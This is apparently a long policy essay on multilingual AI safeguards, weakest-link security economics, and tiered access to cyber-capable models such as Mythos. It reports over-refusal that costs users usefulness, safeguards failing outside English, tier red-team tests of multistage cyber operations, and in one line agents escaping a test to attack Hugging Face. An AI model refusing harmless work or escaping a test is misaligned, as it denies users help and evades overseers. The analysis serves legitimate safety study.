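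### Less protection at a higher price

Safeguards can also make a model less useful, for example when it refuses a harmless question. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) measured whether this loss of usefulness is the same for speakers of different languages. They removed the safeguards from copies of four open-weight models and compared each copy with its original. Both versions answered harmless questions that sounded dangerous, 300 in each of six languages, and another AI model judged which answer was more helpful. The *safety cost* is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge preferred the version without safeguards.

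In most of the models, this loss of usefulness was greater in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai than in English. Speakers of many of these languages also got less protection from harmful answers, a combination Yoon and colleagues call a double penalty. Chinese speakers got nearly as much protection as English speakers but usually lost more usefulness.

Much of the loss would be hard for a user to notice. On two of the three question sets, the safeguards hardly changed how often the models refused, but the judge still tended to prefer the answers given without safeguards, mostly because those answers were more complete and practical. The mother might get a polite answer about her baby's medicine and not know that it left something out.

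Yoon and colleagues conclude that safeguards consistently reduce usefulness more for people who don't use English, but one model they tested, Qwen3, shows the opposite. Its loss of usefulness was 57.4% in English and averaged 47.9% in four other languages. They attribute this to Qwen3's safeguards often failing to switch on outside English, which preserves more usefulness for other speakers but gives them less protection.

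A smaller experiment supports that explanation. Yoon and colleagues trained two copies of a small Qwen3 model on data that differed in only 20,000 examples. One copy got safety examples in English, and the other got ordinary examples in several languages. The safety cost was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in the other languages.

Yoon and colleagues checked the judge against native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese. When neither called a tie, the judge and the speakers agreed about 90% of the time on which answer was more helpful. It is less clear how far to trust AI judges on safety. In the network's test, an AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, most often because it accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful content.

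There is less evidence about other divisions between users. Yoon and colleagues cite research in which models wrongly refused harmless requests associated with particular nationalities, religions or minorities. Their study and the network's used open-weight models, so neither can show whether a company protects its paying customers better than people who use its free version. A cheaper model could be less safe because it is less capable, or safer because it can't do much harm.

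### The sum, the weakest link and the best shot

How much one group's weaker safety measures matter depends on how everyone's measures combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways individual contributions can produce a shared good. The result can depend on their sum, on the smallest contribution (the *weakest link*) or on the largest (the *best shot*). Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates these with a city's defences. The strength of a wall may depend on the total work of its builders or on the height of its lowest point. If the city has several walls, its defence may depend only on the highest one.

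Suppose three laboratories have safety levels of 9, 6 and 2, and a government can pay for three more units at one of them.

| Shared safety depends on | Now (9, 6, 2) | Three units to the lowest (9, 6, 5) | Three units to the highest (12, 6, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| the sum | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| the minimum | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| the maximum | 9 | 9 | 12 |

Looking for faults in a model is roughly a case of the sum. According to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages Evaluation Report*, more than 350 people in nine countries tested four language models for stereotypes in late 2024. Each extra tester may find something new, wherever she works. (The hours aren't perfectly interchangeable, since someone who doesn't speak Malay will miss stereotypes in Malay.)

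If several laboratories each keep a copy of the same secret model weights, the weights are only as secure as the least protected copy, because a thief needs to steal only one. Better security at the strongest laboratory doesn't protect the copy at the weakest. Similarly, a chatbot's safeguard against helping a user poison a neighbour protects the neighbour only as well as it works in the chatbot's worst language.

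If the laboratories are all looking for a vaccine against the same virus, the maximum matters, because everyone can use the best formula and the other two attempts add nothing. But this is true only of the discovery. Each clinic still has to give the injections, and it can't do that without nurses, however good the laboratory is.

### When efficiency requires equality

Now suppose the government can divide all 17 units as it likes. If the sum matters, any division is as good as any other. If the maximum matters, one laboratory should get everything. If the minimum matters, each laboratory should get 5⅔, even if the government sees no value in equality itself, because anything above the lowest level is wasted.

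Varian shows that in a weakest-link case, where everyone's safety depends on the least protected party, all parties should have the same level of protection, even if some face higher costs. If guards cost twice as much in Brune as in Arvel, the best plan is to spend twice as much in Brune so that both are equally protected.

But the argument also holds only if every link has to stay. If the weakest laboratory deletes its copy of the weights, the minimum rises from 2 to 6, which is more than three extra units could achieve. So efficiency requires either raising the weakest laboratory's level or taking the model away from it. A company could likewise protect the neighbour by withdrawing the chatbot in Kiswahili. That would make third parties safer, but everyone who uses the Kiswahili version for something harmless would lose it.

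Many real cases are also less extreme. Cornes (2007) analyses *weaker-link* goods, where low contributions matter most but higher ones still count. Suppose the three laboratories have independent chances of 1%, 4% and 20% of losing the weights this year. The chance that none of them does is 76% (0.99 × 0.96 × 0.8). Halving the largest risk raises this to about 86%, while halving the smallest raises it by less than half a percentage point. Helping the weakest laboratory first is still efficient, but efficiency no longer requires all three to end up equally secure.

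### What happens when nobody coordinates?

Equal effort can be a sign that things are going badly. Suppose Arvel would choose a safety level of 9 on its own, but Brune would choose only 2 because it has few security experts. On Varian's analysis, if safety depends on the sum of their efforts, Arvel will contribute 9 and Brune nothing, since Brune already has more safety than it would choose on its own. Both are protected at 9 despite their very unequal efforts.

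If only the minimum effort matters, Arvel won't go above 2, because extra effort would gain it nothing. Arvel and Brune make the same effort and are both poorly protected. They could do even less, since neither has a reason to exceed the other. Arvel then has a selfish reason to pay for security in Brune, which it wouldn't have if the sum or the maximum mattered.

*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the theory with people who contributed in turn. As the theory predicts, people relied on others' contributions least in the weakest-link version and most in the best-shot version. This suggests that a vaccine or a new testing method, which one country can supply for everybody, may need an agreement about who will pay for it. Without one, each country may wait for another to begin, and nobody may supply it.

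Varian also finds that when people have different costs, adding participants makes a system more reliable if reliability depends on the sum of their efforts, because the group is likelier to include someone with low costs. If reliability depends on the smallest effort, adding participants makes the system less reliable, because the group is also likelier to include someone with high costs. Adding testers therefore tends to make a model safer, while adding laboratories that hold its weights tends to make theft easier.

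### Equal rules, equal effort or equal risk?

The argument from shared interest does not apply to the dose safeguard. The mother's safety depends on how the chatbot answers her in Kiswahili, and improving those answers does not make English speakers safer. If she has a claim to equal protection, it must have some other basis.

"Equal protection" could mean that the company applies the same *rules* in both languages, puts the same *effort* into both, or leaves both groups with the same *remaining risk*. Suppose that without safeguards, 10 in every 1,000 medical answers would be dangerous in English and 40 in Kiswahili. The company writes one rule against dangerous advice and hires the same number of testers for each language. Because the model works better in English, the safeguards remove 80% of the dangerous answers in English but only 50% in Kiswahili. English speakers face 2 dangerous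 answers per 1,000 and Kiswahili speakers face 20, although the rules and the effort were equal. To reduce the Kiswahili figure to 2, the company would have to remove 95% of the dangerous answers in that language.

Even that might not equalise the risk that matters most. If Kiswahili-speaking families live further from a doctor, the same wrong dose is more likely to kill a child. Amartya Sen objected to equal incomes for a similar reason.

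Equal remaining risk is closest to what people want from protection, but it can conflict with preventing as much harm as possible. Suppose the chatbot gives 30 million medical answers a month in English and 1 million in Kiswahili, and one month's work could halve the number of dangerous answers in either language. Work on English would prevent 30,000 dangerous answers a month (one per 1,000 answers), while work on Kiswahili would prevent 10,000 (ten per 1,000). A utilitarian would choose English if the errors were equally harmful. A prioritarian would choose Kiswahili only if preventing an error there counted for more than three times as much, perhaps because the families were poorer.

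The size of each group hardly matters for the poison safeguard, because the neighbour is in danger as long as the safeguard is weak in either language. Speakers of small languages can therefore expect a company that cares only about efficiency to fix the failures that endanger everybody, but not those that endanger only them.

### Making two numbers equal

A developer who decides to equalise remaining risk still has to choose how. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that computer scientists have often chosen badly in systems that sort people, for example to decide who gets a loan or a cancer scan. Researchers usually call such a system fair if some measure of its performance is the same for different groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues found that methods for achieving this often make the system worse for the group it served better.

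Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it finds 90 of every 100 future cancers in white patients and 70 in Black patients. The developers can make it flag more Black patients, so that it finds 80 of their cancers but also leads to more unnecessary scans. If they think going further would cause too many false alarms, they can still close the gap by making the system miss ten more cancers in white patients. That last step brings both groups to 80 without helping any Black patient.

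This can happen without anyone intending it. The usual methods search for the most accurate system that satisfies the equality condition. They change the least certain predictions, because those changes reduce accuracy least. Both groups contain uncertain cases, so lowering one group a little and raising the other a little reduces accuracy less than doing all the raising in one group.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on income and credit data. In both, the gap between groups shrank partly because the better-served group did worse. They also cite a study of computer vision in which most methods narrowed the gap by lowering the average detection rate for every group. Researchers can easily miss this if they report only the difference between groups, which is zero whether both groups score 80 or both score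 95.

Their alternative is a *minimum rate constraint*. A hospital could require the cancer system to find at least 85% of cancers in every group, rather than an equal percentage in each. Finding a smaller share of white patients' cancers wouldn't help the system meet that requirement. On the income data, this approach raised the rate of favourable decisions for women without lowering the rate for men.

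Levelling up has drawbacks, as Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge. It usually reduces accuracy more than levelling down does for the same degree of equality, which for the cancer system means more people having scans they don't need. If the hospital can do only 1,000 scans, it may also have to take some from one group to give more to another. The argument against levelling down is strongest when nothing is scarce, such as when a better prediction for one patient takes nothing from anyone else.

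Some later work on language models reports more than a single gap. The network published results for each language, which shows whether a gap closed because the worst result improved or the best one declined. Yoon and colleagues also report levels, but their summary measure is the difference in safety cost between English and another language. A developer could bring that difference to zero by making English answers as unhelpful as the rest. Qwen3 gives speakers of other languages little protection, yet its negative score on this measure appears to favor them.

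### Safeguards that refuse everyone

The company could also make its chatbot refuse every question about medicines, in both languages. Suppose people who get no medical advice from it have a well-being of 5. Good advice raises this to 8 for English speakers, but unreliable advice lowers it to 3 for Kiswahili speakers.

| | English speakers | Kiswahili speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 8 | 3 |
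| Refuse everyone | 5 | 5 |
| Refuse only in Kiswahili | 8 | 5 |
| Answer everyone, after improving Kiswahili | 8 | 7 |

Refusing everyone isn't levelling down compared with answering everyone, because Kiswahili speakers gain two points. But compared with refusing only in Kiswahili, it is open to the levelling-down objection, because English speakers lose three points and nobody gains. A fair assessment of a general refusal should therefore compare it with the narrowest refusal that would make people just as safe, rather than only check whether it makes somebody safer.

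A refusal to help anyone design a pathogen will often pass this test, because if the refusal applied in only one language, people could get help in another and endanger everyone. The refusal may fail the test if the company can reliably identify vaccine researchers and answer only them.

Refusing only in Kiswahili could also insult Kiswahili speakers, a harm the table leaves out. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that the way people become equal or unequal can express contempt for some of them. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them all. White residents lost their pools too, but the city had shown Black residents that it would rather have no pools than integrated ones. A notice that the chatbot gives medical advice only in English isn't as bad, but Kiswahili speakers might reasonably suspect that the company doesn't think they're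 worth the trouble.

The company might also never improve the Kiswahili version if it is already earning money from the English one. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept levelling down as a temporary tactic in such cases. In Benton County, Oregon, officials stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry, and gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. Developers could similarly hold back a model until it works acceptably for every group, so that their most profitable customers have a reason to want it fixed.

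Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much sooner the improvement comes. Suppose the points in the table are per month and the two groups are the same size. Refusing everyone for two months takes 6 points from each English speaker. Each Kiswahili speaker gains 24 points if the Kiswahili improvement comes a year sooner, but only 4 if it comes two months sooner. If there were thirty English speakers for every Kiswahili speaker, total well-being would fall even with the year's gain. The tactic is hard to defend for a small language unless the refusal is very short or the danger is much greater.

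### Local standards and a common minimum

So far the company has decided what counts as a dangerous answer. People in different countries may disagree with its decisions, and sometimes with one another. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) presents a safety test and a filtering model for Taiwanese Mandarin. The paper argues that a system needs knowledge of Taiwan's culture to recognise harm there, and that further training on translated examples isn't enough.

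The network's test supports part of that case. Reviewers at Canada's institute judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some of the prompts meant to test malicious use no longer made sense as tests. Models also tended to avoid refusing directly in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where a direct "no" would seem impolite. A worldwide rule that models must refuse explicitly would count some safe answers as failures.

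This is a good argument for local judgement about how to recognise harm, but a weaker one for letting each country decide how much harm to allow. A government could call criticism of its ministers harmful, or decide that a minority's language doesn't need testing. If the harm crosses borders, a low standard in one country also affects people elsewhere, and when everyone's safety depends on the least protected country, that country's standard limits how safe the others can be.

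Safeguards that protect third parties should probably meet a common minimum, with more local choice about those that protect users. Even for users, some failures are bad by any standard, such as telling a mother a dose that would kill her baby. The 2024 paper *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* examined five models in the 24 official languages of the European Union and proposed mandatory assessments of models' capabilities and vulnerabilities in different languages. This would set a minimum for testing, but not yet for the results models must achieve.

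A minimum standard for results should apply to the language with the worst results, not to the average across languages. If a model's answers are acceptable 95% of the time in three languages and 50% in a fourth, its average is about 84%. A model that scores 80% in all four has a lower average, but no language group gets unacceptable answers half the time. Yong and colleagues draw the same distinction between average and worst-case scores.

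Varian's analysis also suggests how to enforce a minimum. In a weakest-link case, a court should set a level of *due care* and make a party pay only if it falls short. Each party then has a reason to meet the standard but not to exceed it. Making one party compensate the other for every failure doesn't work, because a party that expects full compensation has no reason to be careful. Varian counts both parties' costs when setting the level of due care, so the right standard for Arvel and Brune depends on Brune's costs too, not just on what Arvel can easily afford.

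### Who can check?

A minimum protects people only if somebody can tell when a model falls below it. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) reports that Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the language test, and that Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. Kenya was the only African country, and it also joined the network's separate test of AI agents (2026). Participation doesn't measure capacity, since an institute with three employees would be listed in the same way as one with three hundred.

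How the institutes divided the work shows which parts of testing one country can do for others. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages and put the datasets and testing software online. That part is close to a best shot, because a country without an institute can now download the software instead of writing its own. But human reviewers still had to read the answers in each language. The network chose languages that its members' staff could speak, so it included Farsi and Telugu even though neither Iran nor India took part.

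A government with nobody available to read the answers could use an AI judge, but the judge would miss some of the harmful answers that follow a warning. It would also have trouble with answers that mix languages or make no sense. In one Telugu example, the model drifted into English and invented facts about an actress the prompt hadn't mentioned. A reviewer who knew Telugu could see at once that something had gone wrong, but a regulator who didn't might record only that the model had given no instructions for a crime.

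## When may a developer give some users more than others?

If a developer can distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone trying to make a poison, it can treat them differently. It can relax the safeguards on the researcher's account, sell her a stronger model, or let her use a new one months before everyone else. Doing this deliberately is called *differential access*, and the usual aim is to give defenders more access than attackers. Most examples so far come from computer security, where defenders often need the same skills as attackers.

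### Three ways to favour defenders

How much a developer should restrict a model depends mainly on how much damage the model could do. If the risk is low, the developer can *promote access* by releasing the model openly and helping important defenders use it, for example with free credits.

If the risk is higher, a developer can *manage access* by sorting users into tiers. Everyone might get a version with full safeguards, vetted researchers might get one that can show whether a software flaw is exploitable, and the makers of operating systems might get one with few limits.

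The most cautious approach is to *deny by default*, which suits a model that could give a small criminal gang the abilities of a state's hackers. A few defenders should still get access, because attackers may steal the model or build their own. The developer could also keep the model to itself, run mock attacks for other organisations, and give them only the results.

The choice of defenders depends on their *criticality* and *maturity*. Criticality is how many people would suffer if an organisation failed. Maturity is how well it could use the model and keep it from people who would misuse it. The maker of a popular operating system rates highly on both, so it is among the first to get access. An independent researcher who looks for flaws in free software is less critical, but her work can protect many other people.

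Hospitals and water companies are harder cases because they are critical, but many have old equipment, weak security and no staff who know much about AI. Giving a hospital a powerful model could do more harm than good if a criminal stole the hospital's login. It is often better to help these organizations through their suppliers, since one security firm may protect hundreds of them. They may also need simpler help first, such as making logins more secure. The criminals whose attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a large American fuel pipeline, in 2021 got in through a remote login protected only by a password.

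### Who could use Mythos?

Anthropic's policy for Mythos Preview was initially close to denial by default. In April 2026, *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It has since widened access in stages.

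| 2026 | Who could newly use a Mythos model | Main criterion |
|---|---|---|
| April | About 50 organisations | They build or maintain critical software |
| June | About 150 more, based in over 15 countries | A successful attack on their code could be catastrophic |
| August | Business customers, through a scanning tool | They scan their own code |
| October | Verified security teams and individuals | Their work, identity and security controls |

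The June group included power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Other customers got Claude Fable, a public version that blocks risky work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 use the same underlying model. Users without Mythos therefore lack certain permissions rather than better weights, and a chip shortage doesn't explain the difference.

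In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate scheme that had given vetted security professionals looser safeguards on its other models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three tiers. *Defense Access* covers work such as analysing malicious software and checking whether a suspected flaw is real. *Red Team Access* adds mock attacks on systems the user has permission to test. *Specialized Access* has the fewest blocks and is for organisations that test power grids, flight systems and the like. Anthropic reviews applicants for this tier with the US government, and Glasswing members moved into it automatically.

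Anthropic tested the tiers by having another model, Opus 5.5, attempt ten multistage cyber operations five times each. Without verification, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, the lowest tier, they blocked 46 and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, the middle tier, they blocked none and 34 succeeded, about the same as the model's success rate with no safeguards, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). So, at least on Anthropic's own test, Defense Access adds little attacking power, while Red Team Access adds a great deal.

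OpenAI has also restricted some releases. In April it offered GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, only to selected "trusted" users, as Digital Rights Foundation's *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026) reports. Through its Daybreak initiative, it gave a limited group a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5 that was reportedly about as capable as Mythos, according to Leicht. OpenAI seems to have kept a separate cybersecurity version in the next generation. When Anthropic compared Mythos 5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, it listed GPT-6 Cyber's score for cybersecurity.

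### Did early access lead to repairs?

Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that people had missed for 27 years. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic reported this flaw and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, and developers had repaired both by the time Anthropic announced Glasswing. Anyone who installs the repairs is safer, even if they have never heard of Mythos.

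The overall record is less encouraging. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of these were high or critical severity. But Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 released patches, about 7% of the number of flaws found.

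That percentage is very rough. The partners' figures come from only 33 organisations, which ETV Bharat says sorted their findings in different ways. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. A fuller count would add both flaws and patches, so the share repaired could be higher or lower. A released patch also doesn't protect a hospital that hasn't installed it.

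These figures also can't show how many of the flaws criminals would have found first if everyone had received Mythos in April. The case for early access depends mostly on that number, because the partners would presumably have repaired many of the same flaws after a general release.

### How long is the head start?

Defenders keep their lead until attackers can get a similar model without anyone's permission, most likely by downloading its weights. Leicht estimates that companies such as DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, are six to nine months behind the leaders. By that estimate, counting from April 2026, the defenders' lead might end between October 2026 and January 2027.

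Anthropic gave a somewhat later range. In June it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. That would give Glasswing's first partners a head start of about 8 to 14 months. Leicht's estimate is about models in general and Anthropic's is a forecast, so neither measures how far open-weight models lag at hacking in particular.

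Either way, the lead looks short compared with the time repairs would take. If developers release 9,300 patches every six months, repairing 33,000 serious flaws would take about 21 months, even if they ignored the minor ones. The real pace may be faster, since partners may not have reported every patch and many now use Mythos to write them. But Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them. Adding a hundred engineers to repair flaws may therefore help more than adding a hundred organisations to search for them.

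### Can people gain from being excluded?

Differential access is easiest to accept when it also protects those who don't get the model. In an invented example, suppose a small hospital's chance of a serious break-in next year depends on who has a powerful model for finding software flaws.

| Who has the model | Hospital's risk |
|---|---|
| Everyone, from the first day | 12% |
| Large software firms, which repair only their own systems | 10% |
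| Large software firms, which share repairs with everyone | 6% |
| Those firms and every hospital with good security | 5% |
| Those firms and every hospital, however weak its security | 8% |

If the firms share their repairs, the hospital is much safer without the model than if everyone had it. If they don't, the hospital gains little from the firms' early access.

The last row shows why a hospital might want to be excluded. When every hospital has the model, criminals can steal it from the least secure one and use it against the rest. All hospitals are therefore safer under a rule that excludes those with weak security, though each might like to be the only exception. A hospital with good security has a stronger complaint if the developer refuses it, because admitting all such hospitals would reduce the risk from 6% to 5%.

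Glasswing originally required partners to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic now lets them tell regulators, open-source developers and the public, provided they follow the usual rules for disclosing flaws responsibly. Large American banks passed findings on to community and regional banks. Becker's Hospital Review quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the partners had initially asked for confidentiality. This was understandable, because thieves could use a list of a bank's unrepaired flaws, but the rule also prevented partners from warning outsiders.

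Outsiders can also benefit from the model without being able to prompt it. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that security companies would build Mythos into tools that hospitals and utilities already use. A hospital might receive a list of suggested patches, but it couldn't ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software.

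### Who decides, and in whose interest?

Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani organisation, asks who defines a "legitimate" user and how researchers outside Western institutions will get fair treatment. A company that sells a model can hardly be neutral when it decides who deserves access.

The best defense of letting a developer decide who gets access is that somebody has to, and that releasing a dangerous model to everyone is also a decision made on other people's behalf. But this doesn't show that the developer should make the final decision. Anthropic itself suggested in April that an independent body with public and private members might be ideal for this work in the medium term.

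Government review is a check on the company, but governments have interests too. Leicht points out that an intelligence agency that keeps a store of secret software flaws would want to know which ones a new model can find, so it could use them before everyone else installs the patches. An outside reviewer should therefore not be an agency that benefits from unpatched flaws.

Another objection is that early access favours large American firms. Leicht describes how security start-ups and allied governments were disappointed to see a short list of US-based companies. Starting with such firms made sense because a repair to a major operating system or browser protects people all over the world. The June expansion also added organisations from more than 15 countries.

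This argument justifies Microsoft's early access for repairing Windows better than it justifies some of the partners' other advantages. Two partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. If early access helps them improve those products as well as repair flaws, they gain an edge over smaller competitors that is unrelated to how many people depend on them. A developer could reduce this unfairness by allowing the earliest access only for repairs, or by admitting smaller security firms that can keep the model safe.

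Commercial motives are harder to rule out, because a company can describe a business decision as a safety decision. In mid-2025, Anthropic cut off access to Claude for Windsurf, a company that made a coding tool, after reports that OpenAI might buy it. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that was joining a rival. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), who describe the case in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, want the law to forbid leading AI developers from discriminating unjustly in price, speed or quality, as it once did for railways and telephone companies.

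This proposal is about competition, but it also suggests a way to test security restrictions. A developer should be allowed to refuse a user who might leak a dangerous capability, provided it would also refuse an equally risky user who was no threat to its business. An auditor could check this by comparing the applicants the developer accepted with those it rejected.

### Mistakes and lost inventions

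Any screening process will turn away some people it should admit. In an earlier version of its rules, Anthropic said it expected to decline some eligible applications. By early December, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) let applicants reapply after seven days, but also let the company narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it saw activity that violated its policies.

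Users of OpenAI's forum describe how a mistake can affect them. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, one user says that a fault removed their access and support staff told them to apply again. The user says the system then rejected them as ineligible, and staff said they couldn't restore the earlier approval. Another user, in *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, complains of failing verification without explanation. These accounts are unverified and don't show how common such problems are.

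Letting people reapply quickly is a reasonable remedy when they were refused over a missing document. It helps less when an applicant thinks the developer misjudged her, since the same developer decides again. Developers may not want to explain every refusal in detail, because that could help a criminal write a better application. They could still tell the applicant which requirement she failed and give the full reasons to an independent reviewer.

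Restrictions can also prevent inventions, like the crop treatment that a botanist in Brune might have found. Leicht agrees with critics that keeping start-ups from the best models is bad for innovation. Anthropic can reply that Fable gives everyone the same underlying model for most purposes, but safeguards sometimes block harmless work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* mentions an update to the biology safeguards on Fable 5 that greatly reduced false alarms, so researchers had presumably been losing useful answers before the update.

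The rules for security companies also exclude some new products. Anthropic lets approved firms use Claude to examine a customer's systems, or sell defensive tools that use Claude but that customers can't direct. It doesn't yet accept applications for products whose customers give the model their own instructions. A start-up with a good idea for such a product has to wait, however trustworthy it is. This is a real drawback, and it is easier to defend if the wait lasts a few months than if it lasts several years.

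### Is a model safe enough if honest users can't do harm with it?

Some people would go further and stop trying to make the most powerful systems safe for the public. According to the *good-faith actor principle*, a technology should be safe when well-meaning people use it but need not be when malicious people do. Society could then keep the technology away from malicious users, as it tries to do with nuclear materials.

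The principle has some appeal. Safeguards make models less useful to honest people, so it seems wasteful to burden a vetted laboratory with precautions meant to stop terrorists. The public could still get medicines and software fixes without using the model that produced them.

But people the developer never approved may also use its model, by stealing an approved user's login. Suppose 10,000 organisations apply, 100 of which are malicious, and the developer admits all 9,900 honest applicants and only one malicious one. If each honest organisation has a 0.1% chance of having its login stolen during the year, thieves will get into about ten accounts, so theft will let in about ten times as many attackers as screening errors do.

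If a developer removes safeguards because all its users are honest, an attacker who steals a user's login can do more damage. One such attacker might be enough to cause a disaster if the model can design pathogens. If the model finds software flaws instead, the damage depends more on how quickly the developer notices the theft.

Good intentions don't prevent accidents either. OpenAI meant no harm when it ran the test from which its agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face. The good-faith actor principle does at least rule out that failure, because it requires a system to be safe when well-meaning people use it. Keeping a system from the public doesn't ensure that it meets this standard.

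Anthropic also guards against misuse by the users it approves. Its safeguards block users from deploying ransomware even in the Red Team tier. By December, it had limited each organisation to 75 approved users in that tier and 25 in the Specialized one. It requires customers to let it keep records so that it can look for misuse, though it exempts some that already have a right to keep their data private.

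A better principle is that a system should be safe in the hands of everyone who could realistically gain access to it, including thieves and careless employees. Restricting access reduces the number of those people, so it can justify weaker safeguards, but the safeguards should still account for anyone who could get access despite the restrictions.

### What could an excluded user accept?

A developer that favours some users owes the others a reason they could accept without already trusting the developer. The usual reason is that giving defenders a head start makes everyone safer, so the developer should have to show that its arrangement fits that reason.

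A developer must use *relevant criteria*. It can consider how many people depend on an organisation, and whether the organisation can use the model well and keep it secure. It shouldn't consider whether the organisation competes with the developer or buys the developer's other products.

Outsiders also need *proof that they benefit*. A developer should publish how many serious flaws its partners have repaired, how long the repairs took and, as far as possible, how many users have installed them. Counting the flaws that partners find isn't enough, because users remain exposed until those flaws are repaired.

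A head start gives only a temporary advantage, so the restriction needs an end date. The developer could set a date in advance or promise to reconsider when an open-weight model reaches the same level. Once such a model exists, criminals can get the capability anyway, and the head start is no longer a reason to withhold it from defenders. For a model that can design pathogens, a fixed date could be reckless, so the developer should instead have to justify the restriction again at regular intervals.

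Finally, there must be *review and appeal*, because the developer will sometimes apply good criteria badly. The reviewer should be independent enough to overturn decisions and should examine the pattern of refusals as well as individual complaints.

In April 2026, a hypothetical hospital with 60 beds and one computer technician would not have been among the organisations Anthropic had chosen, although Becker's reported that leaders of health systems hoped to take part. By October it could apply for Defense Access, since ENTER.CO's *Claude ciberseguridad* lists regional hospitals among the eligible operators of critical infrastructure. It would have to prove its identity, pay for a plan and meet the security rules, which from 15 December include a phishing-resistant login check. By then Anthropic aimed to answer such applications within two days.

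Suppose Anthropic refuses because the hospital's logins rely on codes sent by text message, which criminals can trick people into revealing. This is a relevant reason, since a stolen login would endanger other hospitals. But if Anthropic tells the hospital exactly what is missing, the hospital can fix the problem cheaply and apply again after a week.

Suppose instead that Anthropic refuses because the hospital treats too few people. This could justify serving the maker of the hospital's X-ray software first, because the maker can repair a flaw for every hospital that uses it, but it couldn't justify refusing the hospital permanently, especially if serving one more hospital costs Anthropic very little.

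In the meantime, the hospital should ask what protection it gets from those who were admitted. If the maker of its X-ray software has early access and sends repairs promptly, the hospital loses little by waiting, and it may not be allowed to change the software on its own anyway. A security firm could also use Claude to examine the hospital's network and give the technician a finished report. If the maker has gone out of business and the hospital can't afford a security firm, the hospital bears the risk of the arrangement without the benefit, so it has a strong claim to direct access or to have someone with access do the work for it.

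The hospital's claim becomes stronger once criminals can download a comparable model. Anthropic's published rules set no date or event that would end the restrictions, so the hospital can't tell how long it has to wait. The rules also offer no appeal to anyone outside the company.

A developer may refuse applicants for reasons they can't change. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. A hospital refused because of its government's laws can't qualify by improving its security. The risk may be real, but the hospital didn't create it, so the hospital has at least as strong a claim to repairs and outside help as one that could qualify by changing its logins.

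## What do states with advanced AI owe to states without it?

If Anthropic refuses to serve a hospital because of the laws of the hospital's government, the hospital can at least ask the company to reconsider. But the company had no choice on 12 June 2026, when the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered it not to give foreign nationals access to its newest public model, Fable 5, or its newest restricted model, Mythos 5, without a licence.

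### Nineteen days without Fable

The order covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented because it applied export controls both to AI models and to the service of providing access to them.

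Anthropic had released the two models three days earlier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available.

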